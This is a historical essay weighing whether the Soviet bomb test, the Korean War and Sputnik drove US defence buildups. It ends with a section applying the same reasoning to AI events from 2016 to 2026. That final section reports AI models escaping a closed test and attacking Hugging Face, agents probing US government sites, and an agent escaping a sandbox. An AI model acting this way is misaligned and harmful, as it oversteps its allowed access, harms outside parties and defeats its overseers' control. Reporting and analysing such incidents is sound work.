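The evidence for 1957 is much better, and it conflicts with the usual account, such as the Eisenhower Library's statement that "Americans reacted with a great deal of fear". A year after Sputnik's launch, the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed the polls for a seminar in Washington and concluded nearly the opposite. The table gives the main results from the seminar's record, International Affairs Seminars of Washington's *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), which gives few exact dates and no sample sizes.

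| Survey | Where | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Survey Research Center, about April 1957 | Whole country | Half had never heard of an earth satellite |
| Sidney Hollander Associates, before and after the launch | Baltimore | About 17 per cent had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, with little change afterwards |
| Gallup, after the launch | Washington and Chicago | 50 per cent saw a blow to American prestige |
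| *Minneapolis Star and Tribune*, after the launch | Minnesota | 65 per cent thought America could launch a satellite within 30 days |
| Opinion Research Corporation, after the launch | Not given | 13 per cent thought America dangerously behind, 36 per cent behind but able to catch up, 46 per cent at least level |

Michael concluded that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public". Interviewers had similar impressions. A reporter in Sheboygan, Wisconsin, mostly got a grin and a joke. Samuel Lubell, who interviewed people in New Jersey, was less sure. He thought people there were hiding some misgivings and wanted the country to do something to catch up.

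Many Americans nevertheless thought the Soviets were ahead. American Heritage reports a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed that the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets, close to the 49 per cent in the Opinion Research Corporation's survey who thought their country was behind. Most of them expected it to recover, however, and only about one American in eight saw a dangerous gap.

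None of the Sputnik polls that Michael reviewed included a question about defence spending or the taxes to pay for it. Kriesberg and Klein show that in the late 1950s more people thought the country was spending too little on defence than too much. A politician who wanted a larger budget could therefore expect some support, but respondents' calm answers about Sputnik cannot show how much they would have been willing to pay for defence.

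It is also difficult to say how much Sputnik changed opinion, because most pollsters began asking about it only after the launch. An exception is ICPSR's *News Media Study, 1957*, which contains a national survey from before the launch. Interviewers repeated about a quarter of it six months after the launch. The follow-up, the University of Michigan Survey Research Center's *Survey of Consumer Attitudes and Behavior, Spring 1958* (1992), covers science, scientists and the Russians' scientific work. Asking about missiles and taxes in both surveys would have settled much of this argument.

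### Newspapers, letters and the president

Newspapers at first judged Sputnik's importance very differently. Michael compared the *New York Times*, which gave it a three-row headline, with the *Milwaukee Sentinel*, which ran a short article on page three. According to NASA, the furore took several days to build while opinion-makers worked out what the satellite meant for national security.

Wilkinson read articles, editorials and readers' letters from late 1957 in five large newspapers, *Life* and the trade magazine *Aviation Week*. He concludes that the media largely created the crisis, though he found many frightened people and no single story that everyone accepted. Some readers wrote in to defend Eisenhower or scold commentators for treating him unfairly.

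Letters show which arguments were circulating but not how many people believed them, because few people write and editors choose what to print. Raymond Bauer, another speaker at the seminar, gave an example from the trade debates of 1953 to 1955. Polls showed a majority for the law that lowered tariffs, while 90 per cent of the mail to Congress on the subject favoured protection. A congressman who judged opinion on Sputnik by his mail could have misread it in the same way.

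The order of events in 1957 suggests that elite argument came before official action, and that public alarm, as measured by polls, did not drive either. Two weeks after the launch, *Business Week* reported that the administration planned no drastic change to its missile programme. Editors and members of Congress were already demanding one. *Time* pointed out that the same Congress had just cut about $2 billion from the defence budget. In early November the magazine reported that McElroy had relaxed the Pentagon's spending limits, and two weeks later that Eisenhower had committed himself to large new military spending.

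*Public opinion and external threats* (1994), a study of Eisenhower's declassified papers, finds that he changed many defence programmes to meet what he took to be the public's demands. He admitted privately that at least two-thirds of one supplemental appropriation, of the kind he sought in early 1958, went to calming public fears rather than to real security needs. The study treats this as evidence that presidents respond to public opinion and do not simply manipulate it.

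Michael's polls weaken that claim. He argued that Washington judged public alarm by the amount of news coverage and overestimated it. If he was right, Eisenhower was responding to what editors and senators told him about the public. Sputnik could still have caused the extra spending that way, because a president who believes voters are frightened may act the same whether or not they are. But the polls are too few and too poorly dated to show whether alarm grew after the second Sputnik and the American rocket failure in December. No survey can show what voters would have done to a president who refused to spend more.

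## Historians' counterfactual arguments

Few historians dispute that Truman's large military budgets came only after North Korea invaded the South. They disagree about what he would have done without the invasion. Some think he would have kept spending down. Others think he had already decided to rearm, or that his advisers had reasons for rearming that had little to do with Korea or the Soviet bomb. The argument over Sputnik is narrower because the Atlas missile program was already under way. It mostly concerns how much the satellite changed Eisenhower's plans.

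### Korea as the turning point

Jervis (1980), in *The Impact of the Korean War on the Cold War*, argues that the war brought about most of what people now associate with the Cold War, including high defence budgets, American commitments around the world and a militarised NATO. Some theorists held that the American economy and political system needed large military spending, and others that any world with two superpowers would produce it. Jervis replies that the spending came only after Korea, whatever the American or international system may have needed, and that no other event on the horizon could have taken the war's place.

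The timing is strong evidence against any theory that the buildup was automatic, but weaker evidence against a theory that it was likely sooner or later, since only five years passed between the end of the Second World War and the invasion.

Ojserkis reaches nearly the same conclusion in a weaker form, doubting that the buildup would have happened without the Korean War "or an incident similar to it". He considers the twelve weeks after the invasion decisive. In his view, Truman acted mainly because the attack changed his idea of what Moscow might do in Central Europe, and much less because of the fighting in Korea itself.

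Truman himself gave conflicting accounts of whether the United States would have rearmed without the Korean War. In July 1951 he told Congress that the decision to rearm would have come without the war, "though no doubt in smaller measure". In January 1953 he told a journalist that the invasion was the greatest error of Stalin's career, because without it the United States would have "completely disarmed". Ojserkis thinks the second statement is closer to what Truman felt. It is exaggerated, since the United States was spending $13 billion a year on defence before the invasion. But the first is more suspect, because truce talks had just begun in Korea and Truman wanted Congress to keep funding the buildup if the fighting stopped.

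The historian Samuel Wells wrote in 1979 that the Soviet bomb and the Communist victory in China severely shocked the United States and led to NSC-68, but he also found strong evidence that the administration would not have approved a major increase in arms without the Korean War. His later work concentrates on Korea, and the Wilson Center's *Korea and the Fear of World War III* makes the case for the war's importance. On 2 December 1950, the CIA warned that Moscow might be trying to bring about a general war between the United States and China. A week later, Truman wrote in his diary, "It looks like World War III is here."

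The fear was real, but officials had planned the programme before the Chinese attacked, so fear explains their hurry afterwards better than the size of the forces they wanted.

### Earlier strategy and the fear of weakness

Melvyn Leffler's *A Preponderance of Power* (1992) traces the buildup to what American leaders already wanted. He argues that they shared a set of core values and judged foreign events by them. But Fordham (1997), in *Domestic Politics, International Pressure, and Policy Change*, reports that Leffler also thinks Truman would not have allowed more military spending before the Korean War. Leffler therefore agrees with Jervis about what would have happened without the war, though he dates the motives for the buildup several years earlier.

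Trachtenberg (1999), in *Making Grand Strategy*, traces the basic policy back to July 1945, when Secretary of State James Byrnes accepted Soviet control of Eastern Europe but meant to keep the Soviets out of the West. NSC-68 sought much more, a military advantage so large that Moscow would have to give ground without a shot being fired.

The Korean War brought Nitze the money he wanted for this policy, but the policy never took effect. The forces Truman ordered in late 1950 took two years to change the military balance, and by then he was about to leave office. In January 1953 Nitze complained that the country was becoming "a sort of hedge-hog", unattractive to attack but not very worrying to anyone. By the end of 1954 Eisenhower's government had settled for defending what the West already held.

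Trachtenberg's account allows the Soviet bomb a larger role than Jervis's does. He draws on his earlier essay "A 'Wasting Asset'", about the shifting nuclear balance from 1949 to 1954. If American leaders saw their atomic lead as running out, the Soviet test gave them a reason to hurry, even though it did not change their aims.

### The case that Truman had already decided

Fordham thinks historians have overrated both the Soviet test and the Korean War as causes of the buildup. In the summer of 1949 Truman's budget director, Frank Pace, proposed a lower ceiling for the next defence budget. The National Security Council discussed the ceiling's effects on 30 September, a week after Truman announced the Soviet test, and the president approved the result. The council had an opportunity to restore the money then but did not, so it is hard to argue that the budget was too far advanced for the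 test to change it.

Fordham also finds no evidence that the test converted anyone who had favoured the cuts. Nitze already wanted to spend more. In the spring of 1949 he had heard estimates that stopping a Soviet attack at the Rhine would cost $45 billion, but he expected Congress to provide only $1 billion in military aid. George Kennan, who preceded Nitze as head of the Policy Planning Staff, wrote in February 1950 that the bomb's early arrival was "of no fundamental significance".

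More surprisingly, Fordham claims that Truman decided to rearm in the spring of 1950, before the invasion. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that NSC-68 became national policy that April. Charles Murphy, the White House counsel, was preparing a presidential speech on rearmament for early June. In late May the White House dropped national health insurance and two other popular proposals from its list of urgent bills, which Fordham takes as a sign that it was making room for military spending. On 16 June the diplomat Averell Harriman started a new White House job that included coordinating the "implementation" of NSC-68.

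Fordham attributes the change to the people around Truman. Between September and April the chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, who wanted a balanced budget, resigned. Nitze replaced Kennan, Pace moved to the Army, and Johnson lost much of his influence. By the time NSC-68 reached Truman, rejecting it would have meant overruling most of his advisers. If he had rejected it, the Democrats might also have lost the support of bankers and businessmen with interests abroad.

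This evidence makes it likely that Truman would have asked Congress for something, but it does not show that he would have asked for much. On 23 May he told budget officials that the programme "was definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think". Ojserkis writes that Truman also wanted Johnson to look for another half a billion dollars in cuts that month. Even the people closest to the argument disagreed about who had won. Johnson told associates that his economy programme was dead, while Nitze concluded that rearmament was dead.

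Fordham concedes that nobody can know whether Congress would have agreed. The administration tried to set up regular consultations with five leading Republican senators, but the plan collapsed when the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee objected. Fordham's description of Congress as wanting further cuts is too strong, because the House had voted in May to add to the defence budget.

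The personnel changes were not entirely separate from the Soviet test. On 26 March, Under Secretary of State James Webb first showed Truman NSC-68, which came from a review that the test had helped to prompt. At the same meeting, Webb asked Truman to move Pace out of the Budget Bureau. Even if the test did not change the minds of officials who opposed higher spending, it may have helped their rivals to replace them.

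### The dollar gap and the charge of pretext

Curt Cardwell's *NSC 68 and the Political Economy of the Early Cold War* (2011) offers an economic explanation. After the war, other countries could not sell enough to the United States to earn the dollars they needed to buy American exports, a shortage officials called the dollar gap. According to History News Network's *Is Economics Behind the New Bush Doctrine?*, Washington spent some $22.5 billion between 1945 and 1949 to cover it. The Marshall Plan, which supplied Western Europe with most of its dollars, was due to end in 1952.

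Rearmament was another way to send dollars abroad. The United States could give its allies military aid, order weapons from their factories and station troops who would spend their pay locally. Cardwell believes that Acheson and Nitze produced NSC-68 for this purpose and that the Korean War merely removed the obstacles to its adoption.

Acheson did worry about the shortage. In January 1950 he told senators that it would be a disaster for the capitalist countries "even if there were no communism". But he could also have worried about the Soviet Union, and the later flow of dollars does not prove that officials rearmed to produce it. Matray points out in *Review Essay on Curt Cardwell* that Cardwell himself admits Truman's advisers saw the Soviet Union as the gravest threat to the country's security.

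Matray mainly objects that Cardwell assumes Truman could have carried out NSC-68 without the North Korean attack. Truman and Congress both delayed full rearmament that autumn, when the war seemed nearly won, which suggests he could not have. Cardwell could still be right about the motives behind NSC-68.

Gibbs (2004), in *Pretexts and US Foreign Policy*, calls Korea a "pretext of convenience", an event that officials did not arrange but used to sell a policy they had already chosen. He notes that a National Security Council paper of March 1949 had found little strategic interest in keeping American troops in Korea and had foreseen that the North might invade. He therefore doubts that the invasion shocked anyone.

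The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), however, quotes Pace's recollection that war with Russia as early as 1950 was the last thing any of them could imagine. Even a government that has considered an invasion possible can draw new conclusions about its enemy when it happens. In any case, Gibbs argues that officials could not have persuaded Congress and the public without the invasion. If he is right, the invasion was a cause of the spending as well as a pretext for it.

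### Sputnik and Eisenhower's restraint

Walter McDougall's history of the early space age, *...The Heavens and the Earth* (1985), treats Sputnik as a turning point in what Americans expected of their government. He argues that after the launch, Washington made managing new technology a permanent task of the state. The creation of NASA and the new federal money for science education fit this view well. However, his claim is about institutions and would hold even if Sputnik had not increased the number of missiles built.

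Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) praises Eisenhower for refusing hasty or extreme measures but faults him for failing at "convincing the American people that all was well in the world" (quoted in *Eisenhower for Our Time*). In *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013), Yanek Mieczkowski doubts that most Americans needed convincing, but he too describes Eisenhower's space policy as a response to Sputnik's launch.

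If Divine is right, the size of the American response depended heavily on who was president. Eisenhower turned down most of the Gaither panel's proposals. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been secretary of the Air Force under Truman, demanded an investigation as soon as he heard about Sputnik, and he would probably have accepted many more of the proposals had he been president. Fordham's argument about 1950, that the same event can produce different policies depending on who holds power, also applies here.

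Shanahan disagrees with both Divine and Mieczkowski and sees one continuous space policy from 1954 onwards. But he says his thesis is not a study of missile policy, so we cannot use it to determine whether Eisenhower would have deployed 130 ICBMs without Sputnik.

### Three cases worked through

A counterfactual is easier to judge when the historian changes only one thing and then considers the later decisions separately. The table gives the most likely results of three such changes.

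| Change | Decisions that survive | Decisions that come later | Decisions that disappear or shrink |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet test in 1953, with the Korean War as it happened | Fission plants requested in 1949; money for Korea | Hydrogen bomb order; air defence of North America | NSC-68 and its 1954 deadline |
| No Korean War | Hydrogen bomb order; fission plants; Johnson's $350 million | Atlas study; part of the 1950 expansion of bomb production | Most new divisions, ships and air wings; combat divisions sent to Germany |
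| Known R-7 test, no Sputnik | Atlas; Polaris; spy satellites; Gaither report | Minuteman; faster Polaris; bomber alert and dispersal | Extra Thors and Jupiters; NASA and the education act in 1958 |

A worse supply of uranium might have been enough to delay the first Soviet test until 1953, when the CIA had expected it. Advocates of the hydrogen bomb would then have lost their best argument in the autumn of 1949, and so would Symington, who was still at the Air Force. *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that he told Johnson late that year that the buildup "will have to be accelerated" because the Soviets had shown more technical skill than the most pessimistic experts expected. The Soviet order for a hydrogen bomb would probably have come later too, since Truman's announcement had prompted it.

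Without the Soviet test, Nitze would still have wanted larger forces for Europe, but he would have had neither the president's order for a review nor a deadline. Officials would have been less far along in their planning when North Korea attacked. This might have delayed them by only months, because NSC-68 contained no budget.

If the United States had kept its monopoly on atomic bombs, officials might have felt safer about Europe and spent less on defending it. The buildup would probably have been smaller, though nobody can say by how much.

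The weakness in this argument is that Stalin might have refused to approve the North Korean invasion without a bomb of his own. The Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea would have encouraged him even without one, but if he would not have approved the invasion otherwise, the Soviet test of 1949 was an indirect cause of almost the entire American buildup.

Even if Stalin had turned down the North Korean plan and there had been no Korean War, Truman would already have ordered the hydrogen bomb and the first new fission plants. The Atlas missile study of January 1951 would have had to wait for other funding, but weak warheads held the missile back until 1954 anyway, so the delay might have made little difference.

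Without the Korean War, bomb production would have suffered more. The expansion of October 1950 supplied three of the 14 reactors that made plutonium for American weapons and one of the three uranium enrichment plants. Truman had approved an expansion in peacetime the year before, so he might have ordered some of this capacity later. But he would have had to fund it from a much smaller budget. The war therefore also contributed to the production of thousands of American warheads in the late 1950s.

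Without the Korean War, conventional forces would have differed most. Fordham's evidence points to a request for more money in the summer of 1950, and the budget papers suggest it would have been modest. Eisenhower, who might well have become president anyway, had suggested only a small increase that March. The overseas commitments are even harder to imagine without the war. Ojserkis quotes the diplomat Charles Bohlen, who counted about 450 American bases in 36 countries by 1955. Bohlen thought the Korean War, not the Second World War, had made the United States a world military power.

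**A known R-7 test but no Sputnik**

The Soviet government could easily have rejected the simple satellite it approved in February 1957 and waited for Korolev's heavier one. The US Army could also have launched a satellite first. After Sputnik's launch, Quarles told Eisenhower that an Army rocket could have put up a satellite a year or more earlier.

The six weeks between the Soviet announcement of the R-7 flight and the launch of Sputnik offer a short test of how the United States would have reacted to the missile without the satellite. During those weeks the Pentagon was cutting costs. In October Khrushchev told the *New York Times* that some American statesmen had not believed the announcement, but that after the satellite "only technically ignorant people" could doubt it. He was boasting, but Sputnik did make the Soviet claim harder to dismiss, because anyone with a suitable radio could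 check that the satellite was there.

Without Sputnik, Washington would still have argued about missiles in the winter of 1957–58. The Gaither panel had been at work since the spring, and Symington could already complain, correctly, that the administration was slowing its missile programme to save money. Eisenhower would probably have approved some faster work on Polaris and better protection for the bombers, but later and on a smaller scale, and he would have had little reason to order the additional Thors and Jupiters. NASA and the education act would have lacked the votes they gained because of Sputnik. The moon programme is harder to judge, because Gagarin could still have flown in 1961.

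### Whether another shock would have served as well

In February 1965 the Vietcong killed several Americans at Pleiku in South Vietnam, and President Lyndon Johnson began a sustained bombing campaign against the North. His adviser McGeorge Bundy later remarked that "Pleikus are streetcars". Gibbs explains that officials had already decided to escalate and knew that a suitable incident would soon come along. If the Korean War played the same role in the arms buildup, its absence would have delayed the buildup only until another such incident occurred.

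The years before the Korean War give little support to this idea. Ojserkis lists crises over Turkey, Iran, Greece and Berlin, then the Soviet bomb, the Communist victory in China and China's alliance with the Soviet Union. Some helped bring in extra money, but none came close to tripling the defence budget.

The objection is stronger for the months after April 1950, when NSC-68 was in circulation and its supporters held most of the important posts. A Chinese attack on Taiwan or another blockade of Berlin might then have had more effect than it would have a year earlier. Even so, Truman was still trying to keep spending down in June 1950, whereas Johnson's administration in 1965 was ready to act as soon as it had an excuse. An open invasion by a Communist army changed Truman's mind, but a lesser crisis might not have.

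Other events could much more easily have replaced the Soviet bomb test and Sputnik as shocks. Without the 1949 test, Soviet scientists would still have tested a bomb within a few years, and that test would also have alarmed Washington. Korolev's heavier satellite, which was already in development, weighed well over a ton and reached orbit in May 1958, two months after the American Vanguard programme launched a satellite of about three pounds. Without the first Sputnik, Americans could have claimed to be first into space, but they would soon have had to explain why the Soviet satellite was so much heavier.

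A rival working steadily on a technology will probably produce another surprise if the first one doesn't happen, but nobody was working towards a second Korean War. The substitute-shock argument therefore supports treating the Soviet test and Sputnik largely as accelerants, but it is a much weaker reason to discount the war.

### Plans that nobody pays for

Sceptics about the shocks often point out that the armed services had already planned the weapons they later received, but governments plan many things they never buy. Fordham (2020) writes in *Article Review 958* that budgets either make a commitment real or expose it as "hollow rhetoric". He quotes Wilfred McNeil, the Pentagon's long-serving comptroller, who said he could tell whether the country was able to contain the Soviet Union "by whether you can get the dough".

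Even plans with powerful supporters failed in these years. Congress defeated universal military training in 1948 and gave more money to the Air Force instead. In April 1949 the administration cancelled the Navy's plan for a giant aircraft carrier that could launch bombers against the Soviet Union.

This objection seriously weakens the argument that NSC-68 shows the buildup was coming anyway, because in June 1950 the paper had a committee but still no budget. The objection hardly affects Atlas, which had funding before Sputnik, but it affects Titan somewhat more.

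Even an unfunded plan can influence the buildup that follows a shock. When money suddenly became available in 1950, the Joint Chiefs already had force goals to enlarge, and after Sputnik the Navy already had Polaris to speed up. Without those plans, the same alarm might have led to different weapons, or to the same ones several years later.

Shanahan's argument for continuity has the same difficulty with funding. As he says, Eisenhower's government was developing a reconnaissance satellite before Sputnik. But the Air Force was limiting its research money a month before the launch, and the Pentagon found more money for satellites within weeks after it.

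## Policy and spending before and after AI shocks, 2016 to 2026

Commentators have compared two AI events to Sputnik: AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go in 2016 and 2017, and the release of the Chinese model R1 in January 2025. The chatbot ChatGPT in 2022 and a series of break-ins by AI models in 2026 caused similar alarm. In all four cases, some of the plans or spending that people credit to the event began before it. ChatGPT is the most likely of the four to have raised spending, while R1 had little visible effect on it. The break-ins led two American companies to pause some training, but by early December 2026 no federal law limited how capable a model could be.

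The four checks need some adjustment for AI because companies supply most of the money. Companies have no appropriations, but they publish their capital expenditure (spending on buildings and equipment) and forecast it several times a year. Those forecasts can show what a shock changed, much as press forecasts did in Ramey's study of military spending. The check on private statements is the hardest to apply because few internal papers from these companies or the Chinese government are public.

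### AlphaGo and China's plan of 2017

AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 and Ke Jie of China, then the world's best player, in May 2017. On 20 July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national plan to make the country the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Two weeks later an article carried by the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) called AlphaGo a second Sputnik, this time a wake-up call for China. The investor Kai-Fu Lee made the same comparison in a book chapter that the Canadian broadcaster TVO reprinted.

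The direct evidence that the Go defeats led to the plan is thin. The CNAS article and a report in the online magazine Quartz both relied on the same *New York Times* interview with two unnamed professors who had advised the Chinese government. Quartz reported that the defeats "played a role" in the plan, which could mean that they only sped it up. The CNAS article said that they galvanised politicians to invest, which suggests that they were a cause.

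Chinese officials had begun planning for AI before either match. In March 2015, ministries started drafting a policy called Internet Plus, which the State Council approved on 24 June, according to USITO's *NDRC and MIIT Provide Detail for 'Internet Plus' Action Plan*. AI was only the eleventh item in the policy, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases "AI Plus" Policy*. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) reports that Chinese technology companies had also invested heavily in AI "well before the government set targets".

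A separate AI programme followed on 23 May 2016, ten weeks after the match with Lee Sedol. CSET's translation, *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, describes it as one of China's earliest national strategies for the industry. The programme covered smart home appliances, cars, wearable devices and robots, and aimed to keep pace with world AI technology by 2018 (Xinhua's *China rolls out three-year program for AI growth*, 2016). The government hoped to create a market worth more than 100 billion yuan, about $15 billion, within three years (China Daily's *China unveils three-year program for artificial intelligence growth*, 2016).

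This programme is hard to interpret as evidence because it came between the two AlphaGo matches. It carried the Internet Plus name and dealt mostly with consumer products, so officials were probably working on something like it before the first match, though they may still have moved faster because of it.

The 2017 plan aimed for China to lead the world in AI, whereas a year earlier the goal had been only to keep up. It also covered military security and Arctic exploration. According to OpenGov Asia, the core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and related industries 10 trillion. These are targets for the size of the industry and reveal little about planned government spending. They also do not match the 2016 figures. OpenGov Asia describes 1 trillion yuan as a hundredfold increase on 2016, which implies that the core industry was worth about 10 billion yuan that year. The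 earlier programme had aimed for a market ten times that size by 2018, so the two documents must have been counting different things.

Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo only eight weeks before China's AI plan appeared, so the match probably came too late to shape much of it. The plan's text, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), builds on research programmes that were already under way. If a Go match influenced the contents, it was more likely the one in 2016. But officials had other reasons to be interested in AI by then. DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017) describes a worldwide enthusiasm that had filled Chinese cities with AI conferences, self-driving car projects and chatbot start-ups.

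AlphaGo therefore seems to have sped up the plan. It may also have helped to raise the goal from keeping up to leading, but the accounts of two anonymous advisers are not enough to establish that. More than ten years after the first match, historians would still need the drafts of the plan from before and after March 2016 to settle the question.

### ChatGPT, chip controls and company spending

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, on 30 November. ChatGPT therefore cannot have caused these controls, although people often describe them as part of the race that it began.

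The department tightened the rules in October 2023, and this time ChatGPT might have contributed. But officials also had a simpler reason, which was that the American chipmaker Nvidia was selling Chinese companies a chip, the H800, designed to stay just within the 2022 limits. The new rules covered the H800, and officials would probably have closed that gap even without ChatGPT to make their first set of controls work.

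ChatGPT's effect on companies was larger, though it took a year to appear in their total spending. The table gives capital expenditure by calendar year, in billions of dollars, from the four companies' published accounts. Amazon's figures include warehouses and delivery vehicles as well as data centres.

| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 32 | 53 |
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 |
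| Meta | 31 | 27 | 37 |
| Microsoft | 25 | 35 | 56 |
| Total | about 150 | about 150 | about 230 |

Meta even lowered its spending plans at first. In October 2022 it expected to spend $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023. By February 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release, it had cut the forecast to between $30 billion and $33 billion. Microsoft was the exception, but it had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and was reportedly discussing a further investment in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. It announced that investment in January 2023.

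Chip orders changed before total spending did. In May 2023 Nvidia forecast sales of $11 billion for the coming quarter, while analysts had expected about $7 billion. Companies were therefore moving money to AI while their overall budgets stayed flat, just as the Pentagon had moved money to missiles after Sputnik.

It is harder to say how much of this would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI had finished training a stronger model, GPT-4, in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so GPT-4 would probably have impressed the same executives a few months later. Unlike Sputnik, ChatGPT was also a product with paying customers. Companies may have built data centres in 2024 to meet demand for AI services, which might have grown without any sudden surprise.

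So ChatGPT at least sped up the rise in company spending. It may also have caused part of the higher level, because rivals committed to large data centres when they saw how quickly ChatGPT had gained users. Four years of figures show that spending rose steeply, but they cannot separate the effect of the launch from that of the better models that followed.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the spending forecasts

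On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched o1, then one of OpenAI's best. DeepSeek had said that the training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost only $5.6 million. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary published that month by RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares this with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. It also notes that DeepSeek's full costs, including hardware, labour and experiments, were much higher. On 27 January American technology shares lost about $1 trillion in value.

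The Stargate project, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI, became public on 21 January, a day after R1's release but six days before the market fell. Builders were already at work on its first site in Texas. Stargate was therefore not a response to the panic over DeepSeek. Most of the $500 billion had yet to be raised.

Investors sold shares because R1 suggested that companies could make good models with far fewer chips. If executives had agreed, they would have lowered their spending forecasts over the next few weeks. The table shows the forecasts they made in that period.

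| Company and period | Before 27 January 2025 | First statement afterwards | Late October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, year to June 2025 | $80 billion | Plan still on track | Year already over |
| Meta, 2025 | $60–65 billion | Unchanged | $70–72 billion |
| Alphabet, 2025 | No figure published | $75 billion | $91–93 billion |
| Amazon, 2025 | No figure published | About $100 billion | About $125 billion |

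No effect of R1 is visible in these forecasts, in either direction. Meta published its forecast on 24 January, when its engineers could already have studied R1, and did not change it five days later. Alphabet's $75 billion was well above the roughly $60 billion that analysts had expected, but Alphabet's and Amazon's spending had already risen by more than half in 2024, and both companies said they could not build data centres fast enough for their customers. Neither company had published an earlier figure that could rule out a Sputnik-like effect, in which the threat from China pushed them to spend more.

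Washington's response was also modest. The event led directly to a small measure, as several states and federal agencies banned DeepSeek's app from official devices. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China after it could no longer sell the H800 there. The department relented in July. President Trump ordered a national AI plan on 23 January, before the market fell.

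RUSI doubted from the start that DeepSeek's R1 proved the chip controls had failed. DeepSeek had trained its models on H800s bought before the October 2023 rules took effect, and its founder said access to chips was the company's biggest problem. Officials who wanted tougher controls and those who wanted looser ones could both cite R1, which may help explain why policy moved in both directions within a few months.

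*The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a strikingly small American government response to DeepSeek's R1. It notes that funding for the National Science Foundation tripled within a year of Sputnik. After R1, Trump proposed cutting the same agency by 56 per cent and the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 per cent, though these were requests to Congress and R1 did not prompt them. The post acknowledges that some of the retreat from public research was an older trend, and adds that the big technology companies were spending more than $200 billion a year on research and development, more than the whole federal government. Most of the money for a response had to come through Congress in 1957 but not in 2025, so a frightened public had less influence over the total after R1.

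Beijing's best-known AI policy of 2025 also originated before R1. The State Council published its "AI Plus" guidelines in August, seven months after R1, but the premier had announced the initiative in March 2024. On present evidence, R1 had no visible effect on American spending and only a slight one on policy. This assessment could change, since less than two years have passed and neither government has released records of its internal discussions.

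### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models had treated Hugging Face as a source of material they needed to complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models, whose testers had given them internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

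After Sputnik, Americans worried in 1957 that their country was building too slowly, while the critics of 2026 wanted AI companies to slow down. The useful question is therefore whether the break-ins delayed a buildup or made it smaller.

OpenAI acted first. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its own safety rules. It paused some work on the model, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. On 18 August it announced that it had also slowed its training. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, adds that it moved resources towards safety. The Associated Press dates this first pause to July and ABC News to August. The announcement described the slowdown in the past tense, so OpenAI may have begun it some weeks earlier.

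OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for the decision, the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. The safety rules were older than both. Even without the attack, Astra's test results would have obliged the company to act, though perhaps not to slow its other training.

The second pause is easier to attribute to an event. On 25 September OpenAI stopped training its latest models. An Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), says this came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites. OpenAI later linked the pause to an agent that had escaped from a sandbox, an enclosed computer system for training. It seems unlikely that the company would have stopped that week without these incidents.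 On 23 October it described stronger barriers around its training systems in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which closes with a section on resuming the work. The pause seems to have lasted about a month. By mid-November OpenAI was selling a model under the Astra name.

Anthropic also gave up some speed by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and pausing training it considered non-essential, according to the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026).

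### Promises, proposals and law

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He had thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says he changed his mind partly because of the Hugging Face attack and partly because AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, as it was helping to build its successors.

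If his account is right, the attack hastened his proposal, because the faster progress would have worried him anyway. A sceptic might call the attack a pretext. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its leader asked everyone to slow down. A leading company can gain from a rule that keeps rivals where they are. But Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, and mainly objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic also gave something up by pausing its own work, which makes pure pretext less likely. Outsiders can't judge the mixture of motives without the company's private records.

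The table separates what companies and governments had done by early December from what they had only proposed.

| 2026 | Measure | Standing in early December |
|---|---|---|
| August to October | OpenAI's pauses | Carried out by choice, then ended |
| September | Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Voluntary, at work by November |
| September | American–Chinese exchange of information on AI dangers | Agreed by the two presidents |
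| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed, not legally binding |
| November | Amodei's principles for a federal law | Proposal |
| November | OpenAI's common limits on capability | Proposal |

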